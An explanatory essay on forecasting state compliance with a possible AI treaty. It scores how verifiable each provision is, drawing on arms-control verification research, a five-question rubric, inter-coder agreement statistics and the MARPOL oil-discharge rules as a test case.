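# Scoring how verifiable each provision of an AI treaty is, and choosing its compliance base rate

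## Why forecast compliance provision by provision

Forecasting treaty compliance means estimating how likely the parties are to do what the treaty requires. For a familiar kind of treaty, a forecaster can start by counting how often parties kept earlier ones. No government has signed a treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence, so forecasters have no such record, only proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI that outperforms humans. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, used the draft's central limit as a model but still had to assume who would sign.

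Governments weighing an AI treaty would want to know whether their rivals would keep it. One workable approach is to forecast compliance with each provision (a single obligation in the treaty) separately. For each provision, the forecaster looks for past commitments that were about as hard for other states to check, and starts from how often states kept those commitments.

### Base rates and the outside view

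In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a patient's age, health and medical history when predicting life expectancy. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as population statistics. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and the frequency of the outcome within it is the base rate. In a compliance forecast, the base rate is the share of comparable commitments that states kept.

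The two psychologists argued that people rely on information about the specific case even when it is scanty and unreliable, and their main example was planning. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people are bad at judging that chance intuitively. Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) called reasoning only from the details of a case the inside view, and starting from the class of similar cases the outside view. People now use "outside view" more loosely, as LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* notes, but the strict sense is the useful one for treaties.

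An inside-view forecast of an AI treaty would focus on the leaders in Washington and Beijing, lobbying by AI companies and the state of the AI race. These factors may matter, but they make it easy to tell a persuasive story in either direction. The alternative is to forecast from a class of similar cases. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman claimed only that a properly chosen class shows roughly "where the ballpark is", and he attributed the striking accuracy of one such forecast about his own team to luck.

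Choosing the reference class is the hard part. A publisher predicting the sales of a novel could compare it with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with hardback novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky noted that the widest class gives the best statistics but may be too mixed to compare with the book in hand, while the author's earlier books are a natural comparison but may not cover the range of possible outcomes. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek describes the general problem that one event can be classified in many ways and its probability can change with the classification. Hájek argues that this is a problem for all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that defines probability as frequency.

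It is hard to choose a reference class for an AI treaty. Finke reasonably compares it with nuclear, biological and environmental agreements, since the risk of extinction resembles that from weapons of mass destruction and the forgone profits resemble those under environmental rules. But the comparison doesn't settle which group's compliance rate to use as the base rate. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce this problem when forecasters predict many individual probabilities together, but can't solve it for an individual case, which describes a treaty among a few great powers very well.

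Kahneman and Tversky offered a partial solution for forecasts that lack a reference class. They observed that the cost of developing a novel product is hard to compare with anything, but the percentage by which it overruns its budget is easier to compare, because very different projects share the problem of planning realistically. Similarly, there is no reference class for "Will states keep a treaty against superintelligence?", but there is one for "Will states keep a numerical cap on large, expensive objects when inspectors can visit them?" Using it assumes that how easily others can check a promise predicts compliance better than the promise's subject does. That assumption needs evidence and could be false.

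### Compliance, monitoring, verification and verifiability

Limits on nuclear testing show how these four words differ. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground tests at 150 kilotons. Compliance means doing what the provision requires, whether or not anyone checks, so a state that conducts a 200-kiloton test violates the cap even if nobody finds out.

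Monitoring means gathering data. In an underground nuclear test, for example, seismographs pick up waves travelling through the Earth, and instruments near the blast can record the shock wave expanding through the rock. Verification is the wider process in which parties use such data to judge whether others comply, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* points out that this judgement is political. It can also be wrong, as when some zealous enforcers mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions during the Cold War.

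Verifiability is how reliably and how early other states could detect a violation, given the access that states would accept. Timing matters because, as UNIDIR notes, detection has to leave the other parties time to respond. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Scher and colleagues attribute this exception to the difficulty of detecting underground tests, so verifiability differed between kinds of test even though the weapon and the governments were the same.

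Verifiability also differs from agreed verification, meaning the inspections, declarations and monitoring that an agreement provides for. Negotiators can leave out available checks, or add ones that make a provision easier to verify. For example, START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required each side to uncover missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could confirm what was inside.

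Ifft warns that an inspectorate may know enough to say that a state has broken a rule, but should be careful about certifying that a state has kept one, since inspectors may have visited the wrong site or come on the wrong day. Historical records therefore list only detected violations. If a provision was hard to verify, a clean record could mean that the state complied or that inspectors missed its violations, so a compliance base rate taken from that record is probably too high.

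### Why the whole treaty is too coarse

Real agreements contain promises that differ widely in how well they can be verified. START I limited missiles and warheads and brought hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But for sea-launched cruise missiles, the two sides settled for a politically binding commitment, and Ifft writes that people tend to think such commitments need no rigorous verification. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the safeguards on nuclear material but has no jurisdiction over some of the other provisions. A single compliance rate for either agreement would combine promises that have little to do with each other.

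American law already requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress how far the individual "components" of an arms control agreement can be verified. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, *Verification of compliance*, the Secretary must assume that the other side could use every concealment measure the agreement does not expressly prohibit.

A single forecast for the whole treaty also doesn't show which provision is weakest. Under UNIDIR's definition, a party complies only when it fulfils all its obligations, so breaking one makes it non-compliant. For example, a party might have a 95% chance of keeping a limit on chips, 90% for a cap on training, 70% for a deployment rule and 60% for a research ban (all four figures are invented). If the outcomes are independent, it has about a 36% chance of keeping the whole treaty. They are unlikely to be independent, since a government willing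 to cheat on one promise may well cheat on others. Without any assumption about how the outcomes are linked, that chance could be anywhere from 15% to 60%. A negotiator who saw only the overall figure could not tell that the research ban is the weak point.

AI rules seem to vary widely in how verifiable they are, and one treaty could easily cover both data-centre computations and AI-enabled weapons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after the same five years.

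Four kinds of provision cover most of what such a treaty might contain:

- limits on the number and location of AI chips
- caps on the size of training runs, the computations that produce a model
- bans on research into better algorithms
- rules on deployment, meaning the use of finished models by the public, by AI companies themselves and by armed forces

Most of the sample wording for these provisions comes from the MIRI draft. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the initial members of an Executive Council and would each have a veto. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring and propose changes to the rules. The draft would put larger groups of chips in declared facilities, prohibit training above a set amount of computation and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but checking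 the research restrictions depends on intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers. The draft concentrates on training and contains little about deployment, so wording for deployment rules has to come from elsewhere, including the statements the United States and China made in 2026.

Scher and colleagues call their numerical thresholds guesses and expect that, in practice, several separate agreements would divide up the subject matter. They cite historical precedents for each article but caution that a precedent shows that a measure is feasible, not that it is effective. For a forecaster, this means that treaties with similar clauses are only candidates for a reference class. Calculating a base rate requires counting how many of those clauses the parties kept.

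### What counts as one case

Calculating a compliance rate requires choosing a unit to count, and that choice can matter more than anything else in the forecast. Suppose ten treaties with 20 parties each are all observed for ten years. Three parties, each in a different treaty, each commit one violation that lasts four years. Only eight of the 200 parties ever had both the means to violate and something to gain from it, including the three violators.

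| Unit of counting | Cases | Cases without a violation | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Party | 200 | 197 | 98.5% |
| Party-year | 2,000 | 1,988 | 99.4% |
| Party able and tempted to violate | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |

Every row is correct. The treaty rate depends on how the violations cluster, and would be 90% if all three had occurred in one treaty. The party-year rate is easy to misuse. Compounding 99.4% over ten years gives about 94%, well below the 98.5% of parties that never violated, because compounding treats the twelve bad years as independent when the same three violators account for all of them.

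Which row to use depends on the question. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign, which makes some thirty parties, most of them far from the frontier of AI development. A country that can't carry out a prohibited training run will comply with a ban on such runs whatever its intentions. The interesting question is whether the United States and China will comply. If a forecaster treats their decisions as independent, the chance that both keep a provision is 97% using the party rate, but 39% using the rate among parties able and tempted to violate it.

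That last unit is usually the most relevant for AI, but with only eight cases, one more violation among them would lower the rate from 62.5% to 50%. Someone also has to judge which states were tempted, and it is easy to see temptation in hindsight in a state that got caught. That judgement should rest on what was known before the outcome.

The definition of a violation needs the same care. Ifft distinguishes three kinds of breach: technical or unintentional ones, such as missed deadlines and incomplete data; ones with little substance that become politically important; and ones of real military significance. If 30 of the otherwise compliant parties in the example had filed a declaration late, and the forecaster counted that as a violation, the party rate would fall from 98.5% to 83.5% even though no state had become more dangerous.

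### Split, score, match, adjust

The first of the method's four steps is to split the treaty text until each piece contains one obligation and a clear condition for breaking it. A duty to report a large training run and a ban on the very largest runs are two provisions, even if they appear in the same article. Exact wording matters. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, so a forecaster who counted preparations as violations would be forecasting compliance with a rule the treaty doesn't contain.

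The forecaster then scores each provision's verifiability from 0 to 10 by adding up the points from five questions, each worth up to two. Scores of 8 to 10 put it in the high class, 4 to 7 in the medium class and 0 to 3 in the low class. The scale is new and has no track record, and its main use is to let others dispute the forecaster's reasoning.

Matching means finding past commitments in the same class and counting, in a stated unit, how often parties kept them. The theory behind this step is deterrence. UNIDIR's handbook says that more effective verification makes parties less likely even to contemplate a deliberate violation. It also says that verification can do little about a party that does not mind getting caught, and that states intending to cheat may decline to join a well-verified treaty. If those states stay out, the treaty's good compliance record is partly due to which states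 joined.

The final step adjusts the base rate for what is particular to the case, such as an unusually large temptation or weak agreed verification. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule that limits how far this should go:

estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between the forecaster's past predictions and the outcomes. Where no such record exists, Kahneman and Tversky suggested estimating how often the forecaster would rank two cases correctly, doubling that share and subtracting one. Suppose parties kept 85% of comparable provisions, but an analyst who knows the case well thinks 50% is closer. If she could correctly pick which of two provisions is more likely to be violated 65% of the time, r is 0.3, and the estimate moves 30% of the way from 85% to 50%, which gives 74.5%. Kahneman and Tversky designed the rule for quantities such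 as book sales and cautioned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures, so it is only a rough guide for probabilities. Using it does at least require the analyst to estimate how good her judgement is before she overrides the record.

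## How to score the verifiability of a provision

Researchers have built several scales that resemble measures of verifiability. One covers which checks a treaty provides for, another how easy the technology is to recognise, and a third how developed the monitoring instruments are. A provision can score high on one and low on the others, and none measures whether any party complied with the treaty.

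### What the treaty provides for

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament, keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues), which came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, scored 31 of them for "verification intensity". The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables.

| Variable | What it records | Weight |
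|---|---|---|
| Mechanism count | How many kinds of check the treaty contains | 2.0 |
| Access depth | How much inspectors may see | 2.0 |
| Trigger automaticity | Whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them | 1.5 |
| Phase coverage | How many phases of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Inspector independence | Whether the parties inspect each other or a third party does it | Below 1.5 |
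| National technical means | Provisions on each side's own satellites and sensors | Below 1.5 |

The team set the weights by judgement. It argues that equal weights would overvalue institutional features relative to those that bear directly on weapons. An online tool lets users adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
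| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over other parties' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
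| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

On average, governments design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. Wan and colleagues found that treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher than treaties on low-risk ones. They also found many exceptions, which they attribute more to the politics of each negotiation than to the danger of the weapon. The three highest scores all belong to deals between Washington and Moscow, where each side had the incentive and the capability to demand rigorous checks of the other. The score therefore measures the verification that the parties agreed to, so two provisions that are equally easy to check could score very differently because one set of negotiators got on better than another.

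The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a good test of the score because its inspection rights are unusually wide. The text published by the United Nations gives designated observers "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas". Stations, installations and equipment must be open to them at all times, as must ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. Observers may also fly over any part of the continent. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* notes that they don't have to announce a visit. In 2020, an American team inspected a Chinese station that was still under construction.

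Yet the Antarctic Treaty scores 17.35, slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties never agreed on a verification protocol. Even odder, the Antarctic Treaty can't have received full marks for access if the score is a weighted average. Access depth has a weight of 2.0 and the six weights add up to less than 10, so full marks for access alone would be worth more than 20 points.

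Inspection practice could justify a low score for the Antarctic Treaty, though the six variables don't include how often inspections take place. The treaty has a secretariat, but NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that no administrative body oversees its implementation. Governments also inspect fairly rarely. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, Australia has carried out inspections on 12 occasions since 1963, and when its observers visited the French station Dumont d'Urville in 2023, nobody had inspected it since 1995. Wan and colleagues attribute the low scores of the Antarctic, Seabed and biological weapons treaties to missing protocols or to an emphasis on prevention. The emphasis on prevention probably explains the Antarctic result. A treaty that keeps weapons off a continent leaves no weapon life cycle there to inspect, so it scores lower for not covering phases that it had no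 need to cover.

A forecaster also can't infer much about behaviour from a low score. The Antarctic Treaty scores low, but after one inspection tour the Australian Antarctic Program reported that the places and programmes its team had inspected complied with the treaty's fundamental requirements. This is modest evidence, since it covers only what the team saw, but it doesn't suggest that the treaty is failing. The JCPOA has the fourth-highest score, and the United States still withdrew from it.

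### Whether a violation looks different

Negotiators control a treaty's inspection clauses but not the features of the technology it covers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how those features affect arms control. It rates 24 military technologies on two features, splitting some into periods, for a total of 29 cases.

The first feature is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. The researcher looks at physical properties, how each version is developed, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost per unit. Integration matters because inspectors examining a widely used technology will also learn about much else. The researcher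 weighs the evidence for each feature and rates it "high" or "low", without a formula.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. States faced few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often agreed limits, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted the inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements succeeded with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. States reached almost no agreements. |

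Rockets show how the mechanism works. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit missiles. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this shift more to the differences between the rockets than to better satellites.

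AI scores poorly on these measures. Vaynman and Volpe did a quick coding of technologies outside their data set and rated semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the same as cyber weapons. They expect attempts to control military AI to fail for this reason, and suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities.

That conclusion probably applies to only some AI provisions. Distinguishability, as they define it, compares military with civilian use. An inspector checking a cap on all AI chips, whoever owns them, needs to know only how many chips there are, not what they are for. The wording of a provision can therefore remove much of the recognition problem, but it can do little about integration, because inspectors would still be entering data centres full of commercial secrets.

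Their study is also of limited use for forecasting compliance, because it explains which agreements states managed to design, not whether they kept them. A technology could make an agreement easy to reach and still leave the parties with good reasons to cheat later.

### Whether the instruments exist

Plans for verifying AI agreements often rely on devices that nobody has built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. The ratings are based on technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that engineers use to describe a technology's maturity.

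| Rating | Readiness level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Inspectors visiting data centres |
| Near-term | 4–6 | A registry that follows each chip from factory to scrapyard |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Tamper-resistant counters on chips that record how much computation they do |
| Speculative | 1 | Cryptographic locks that let a training run start only when several governments approve |

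Ansari then judged how well each mechanism would suit four settings, from domestic regulation to a multilateral treaty with its own verification body. The mechanisms a treaty most needs were mostly the least mature, because a domestic regulator can rely on cooperative cloud companies and their billing records, while a treaty body has to check on governments that may be hiding something. Physical inspection and power monitoring are exceptions, since both can be deployed now and suit a treaty well.

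Ansari acknowledges that these ratings reflect one author's reading of the literature, not a formal survey of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Different versions of a mechanism can have different ratings, so it helps to check which version a rating describes. Software that recognises AI training from patterns of power and network use has reached 95% accuracy, and Ansari rates it as deployable in cooperative settings. But nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work, as a government planning to cheat on a treaty surely would, so Ansari rates it only "near-term" for that purpose.

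Working instruments, wide inspection clauses and recognisable technologies don't make anybody comply. To find out whether verifiability predicts compliance, a forecaster has to score provisions and count violations separately, and compare the results only after finishing both.

### Five questions

This rubric, built for this reference, gives a provision 0 to 2 points on each of five questions.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
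|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the limit stated in a countable unit? | It depends on a word such as "dangerous" | There is a number, but the parties could dispute how to count | The parties would all count the same way |
| 2. Does a violation leave a trace visible from outside? | No | Yes, but outsiders could miss it or the violator could hide it at moderate cost | Yes, and it would be very hard to hide |
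| 3. Can observers tell it from permitted activity? | No, even at close range | Only after detailed examination | Yes, on sight or with a simple measurement |
| 4. Can inspectors get access without exposing secrets the parties will not give up? | No | Partly, with restrictions that leave gaps | Yes |
| 5. Would detection come before the violation pays off? | No | Perhaps, with little time to respond | Yes, with time to respond |

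Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily military and civilian uses can be told apart. Question 3 applies the same idea to prohibited and permitted uses, and question 4 covers the problem they call integration. The rubric does not score the inspections a treaty contains, because the forecaster accounts for those only when adjusting the base rate.

A provision is classed as high if it totals at least 8 points, medium if it totals at least 4, and low otherwise. However, a provision that scores 0 on both question 2 and question 3 is always classed as low. Its violations leave no outside trace and look just like permitted activity, so inspectors don't know where to go and wouldn't recognise a violation if they reached the right place. Without this rule, such a provision could still be classed as medium, because full marks on the other three questions would give it 6 points.

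The Antarctic Treaty's ban on nuclear explosions, for example, gets 2 points on each of the five questions, for a total of 10. An explosion is easy to count, seismographs on other continents can detect it, and nothing the treaty permits resembles it. Inspectors may go anywhere, and other governments would know about the explosion long before the violator could turn the results into a weapon.

The ban on military bases is harder to score. The treaty lets armed forces supply research stations, so parties can disagree about what counts as a base (1 point). Satellites can see new buildings on the ice (2), but a radar dish or a runway can serve soldiers as well as scientists (1). Inspectors have free access (2). A large base would take several summers to build, but a few pieces of military equipment inside a research station could go unnoticed for years (1). The total is 7, at the top of the medium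 class, and a slightly more generous coder would put it in the high class.

### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

Many proposed AI rules, as usually phrased, would fail the first question. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses three complementary approaches to verifying such claims, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Natural examples would be, respectively, a visiting inspector, a cryptographic proof and a meter installed in a data centre.

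This means rewriting a goal until someone could be clearly right or wrong about it. The invented example below uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that developers count to measure the size of a training run). Above that threshold, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

| Wording | What is still missing |
|---|---|
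| No party shall develop dangerously powerful AI. | Any agreement on what "dangerously powerful" means |
| No party shall train a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. | A reliable test of what a model can do |
| No party shall train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. | Which operations count, over what period, and in whose buildings |
| Between January and March, no declared data centre ran a job that took any model's training total above 10²⁵ FLOP. | Anything about undeclared data centres |

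The second version is closest to what people worry about, but it depends on testing what models can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms calls evaluating the most advanced models a currently difficult problem. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows the later versions. It turns the broad goal of preventing superintelligence into limits on computation, which inspectors check by tracking chips.

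Even the last version needs a second provision alongside it, such as "no party operates an undeclared data centre with more than a stated number of chips". The two provisions should be scored separately. Inspectors checking the first must learn what happens inside a known building, so question 4 is the difficult one. Inspectors checking the second must find buildings that nobody has told them about, so most of the difficulty is in question 2. A goal that needs both provisions is at least as hard to verify as the harder one.

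Each rewrite has a drawback. Computation is only a proxy for danger, and Ansari cites several studies which argue that better algorithms keep lowering the computation a given ability requires. States could fully comply with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, and systems below the cap could still pose the risk it was meant to prevent. The rubric measures only how well others could check a provision, so a provision that scores 10 may not be worth having.

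### Today's instruments and mature ones

Each provision gets two scores. The first is based only on the instruments that Ansari rates as currently deployable. The second also includes those rated "near-term" and "requires R&D", on the assumption that engineers have finished them and tested them against a government trying to evade them. Neither score includes speculative instruments.

The gap between the two scores can be large. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of a claim that certain computers only run finished models and don't train new ones. To confirm this in detail today, an inspector would have to look at the customer's code or data, according to research that Ansari cites. Few AI companies and no armed forces would allow that, so the claim gets 0 on question 4.

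Cryptography may offer a way around this. A Lawfare article describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and show another party the result. The second party can be certain that the right program ran on the right data, but sees only the result. If such techniques worked reliably across a whole data centre, the claim would get 2 points on question 4, raising its total by 2 with no change to its wording.

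Forecasters shouldn't average the two scores. A treaty that takes effect next year gets today's score, and the mature score becomes relevant only once the instruments are in service. Ansari cites an estimate that monitoring mechanisms on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. On that estimate, if work began now, the monitoring would be in service in five and a half to eight years. For a treaty that runs from before that point to after it, the forecaster can use today's class for the early years and the mature class for the later ones.

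### Why the total can mislead

Adding points lets a high score on one factor offset a low score on another, but detection often fails if any one step is weak. Suppose monitors have a 90% chance of noticing a suspicious building and, if they notice it, a 10% chance of recognising that something illegal is happening inside. The two figures average 50%, but the chance of catching the violation is 9%, because both steps have to succeed.

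The override for two zeros catches only the worst of these cases. A provision that scores 0 on the third question and 2 on every other would still total 8 and be classed as high, even though inspectors couldn't tell a violation from permitted activity. Multiplying the scores would avoid this, but it would wrongly treat them as probabilities. Nobody knows whether the step from 0 to 1 on one question matters as much as the step from 1 to 2 on another.

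The questions also overlap. Inspectors need less access to confirm a violation that is obvious on sight, so a provision that scores well on question 3 will often score well on question 4 for the same reason. The total then counts that reason twice. Wan and colleagues dealt with a similar difficulty by choosing unequal weights. Equal weights are no more objective, but they are simpler and give the forecaster fewer numbers to adjust.

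A forecaster should therefore publish all five marks alongside the total and check whether changing any one of them by a point would move the provision into another class. If it would, as with the Antarctic ban on military bases, it makes sense to run the forecast with both classes and report both results.

### Scoring before counting violations

Anyone who knows whether countries complied with a treaty will find it hard to score its verifiability fairly. Most arms control specialists know that the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale. They will be inclined to say that a violation would have left no visible trace, because the Soviet programme stayed hidden for so long. If enough scores are biased in this way, verifiability will appear to predict compliance even if it has no effect on it.

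In Vaynman and Volpe's procedure, knowing how negotiations ended can influence how a researcher rates a technology. Following their codebook, the researcher rates the technology and then, in the same case study, documents what happened when governments tried to limit it. Someone who knows that talks on anti-satellite weapons collapsed over verification may be inclined to rate military and civilian uses of satellites as hard to distinguish. Researchers also note whether people at the time worried about telling the two uses apart, and much of the evidence for that comes from the negotiations themselves. The codebook's detailed criteria limit the problem but can't remove it.

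The remedy is to have coders publish dated scores before somebody else counts the violations. The coders work from the text of the provision and from what experts knew about detection on the day governments signed it. Hiding the name of the treaty helps a little, although almost any specialist would recognise a ban on biological weapons. It is probably better to find coders who understand satellites, laboratories or computers but have never studied arms control.

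### Checking that two coders agree

If the questions are clear, two people working separately should give similar marks. Counting how often they agree isn't enough, since they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose Anna and Ben each sort the same 30 provisions into the three classes, with these invented results:

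| | Ben: high | Ben: medium | Ben: low | Anna's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: high | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Anna: medium | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Anna: low | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Ben's total | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |

Anna and Ben agree on 8 + 9 + 6 = 23 of the 30 provisions, or 76.7%. The agreement expected by chance is Anna's share of each class multiplied by Ben's, summed over the classes, which gives (10 × 9 + 12 × 13 + 8 × 8) / 900, or 34.4%. Kappa is (0.767 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344), or about 0.64. That is respectable, but with only 30 provisions, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.87.

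All seven disagreements in the table are between neighbouring classes. Plain kappa penalises these as much as a disagreement between high and low. Weighted kappa gives half credit for near misses and comes to 0.72 here. Because the classes have an order, the weighted figure is fairer, as long as the forecaster decides to use it before seeing the results.

When nearly all provisions fall into one class, kappa can be low despite high agreement. If Anna and Ben each put 28 of the 30 provisions in the low class but picked different exceptions, they would agree on 26 provisions, or 87%, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The sample should therefore include many provisions that look easy to verify and many that look hard.

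It also helps to calculate kappa for each question separately. If Anna and Ben agree on countable units but not on whether detection would come in time (the fifth question), that question needs clearer wording, and they should test the new wording on provisions they haven't scored before. High agreement wouldn't prove the scores are right, because two coders who trained in the same department may make the same mistakes. This is another reason to recruit one coder from outside arms control.

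## Whether verifiable rules are better kept: oil tankers and the selection problem

Verifiability scores help a forecaster only if parties keep easily checked promises more often than hard-to-check ones. The international rules on oil pollution are a fairer test of this than a comparison of whole treaties, because they put two kinds of obligation on the same ships, one much easier to check than the other. Whole treaties also differ in their members, subject and decade.

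### Two rules for the same tankers

For decades, oil tankers routinely polluted the sea, as Mitchell (1995) describes in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*. After delivering its cargo, a tanker filled some of the empty tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out the others. About 0.4% of the cargo, some 400 tons on an average voyage, had clung to the tanks, and the captain pumped the oily water overboard before reaching the next port. This put a million tons of oil or more into the sea each year, about twice as much as accidents did.

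MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, contains two sets of rules against discharging oil at sea. One set limits what captains may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, they may release only ballast that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, they may discharge at most 60 litres of oil per mile and, over a whole ballast voyage, at most 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. For a tanker that carries 100,000 tons, that is just under 7 tons, about a sixtieth of the oil that clings to its tanks.

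The other set of rules requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 must have one of these, those built from 1980 to 1982 must have segregated tanks, and newer ones must have both.

| | Limits on discharges | Required equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Careful procedures could save $17,000 per voyage in oil | $5 million per tanker for segregated tanks, plus $1,500 per voyage |
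| Detection | Aircraft and naval patrols look for oil; inspectors at loading ports look for suspiciously clean tanks | Inspectors can check in any port and during construction |
| Sanctions | Prosecution, but for the 60-litre limit only by the state where the ship is registered | Prosecution or detention by the state that finds the violation |
| Record | Discharges of 3 to 30 times the legal limit (1954–1978) | "Almost perfect" compliance |

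Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) found that compliance with the equipment rules was much higher. The figures in the last row come from a summary of his work in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). The discharge figure ends in 1978, when governments adopted the equipment rules, so that row on its own is a before-and-after comparison, but Mitchell's own comparison covers the same countries over the same period. Illegal discharges also continued long afterwards. An OECD paper written after the 1997 Nakhodka spill off Japan reported that ship operators illegally released more oil every year than a series of notorious spills combined.

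The comparison is strong because it holds so much constant. Differences in how law-abiding countries are can't explain why the same countries did so much better on one rule than on the other. Owners and captains also had strong economic incentives to violate both rules. The $17,000 saving doesn't contradict this, because the oil often belonged to someone other than the shipowner. Oil companies supported the 1/15,000 limit because it would force independent tanker owners to save oil that they would otherwise dump.

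A forecaster who looked only at cost and political support would probably have expected, wrongly, that tankers would obey the discharge limits and evade the equipment rules. The industry preferred the discharge limits. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules and accepted them largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost still more.

On the five-question rubric, the equipment rules would get about 9 points. The tanks are easy to count and recognise, inspecting them reveals few secrets, and an inspector can see them before the ship first carries oil. The rules lose points only because someone has to go aboard. The 60-litre limit would get about 6. It sets a clear number, but patrols can easily miss a slick, an observer can't readily tell 50 litres per mile from 70, and a violation is noticed only after the oil is in the water. These scores only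 illustrate the rubric, because the coder already knows the result.

### What else differed between the two rules

Mitchell gives several reasons why the equipment rules succeeded, and verifiability is only part of the explanation. The rules made violations more visible, carried potent and credible sanctions, cost governments little because the checks built on existing infrastructure, and prevented violations instead of merely deterring them.

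Prevention may matter a great deal. Once a ship has segregated tanks, its ballast is clean whatever the captain prefers. An owner decides about those tanks mostly once, when ordering the ship, while a captain without them can break the discharge limits on every ballast voyage. Suppose tankers make 200 such voyages each and captains break the limits on 1% of voyages (both figures are invented). About 87% of tankers would then break the limits at least once, even though captains kept to them on 99% of voyages.

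The sanctions also differed. According to Mitchell's figures, which Downs and colleagues quote, each day of detention cost a tanker operator about $20,000 in lost business, far more than the typical fine. The segregated tanks cost as much as 250 days of detention, so a short delay would not have made cheating unprofitable. But port states could hold a ship until it no longer threatened the marine environment, and it is hard to run a business with a tanker that any port might stop.

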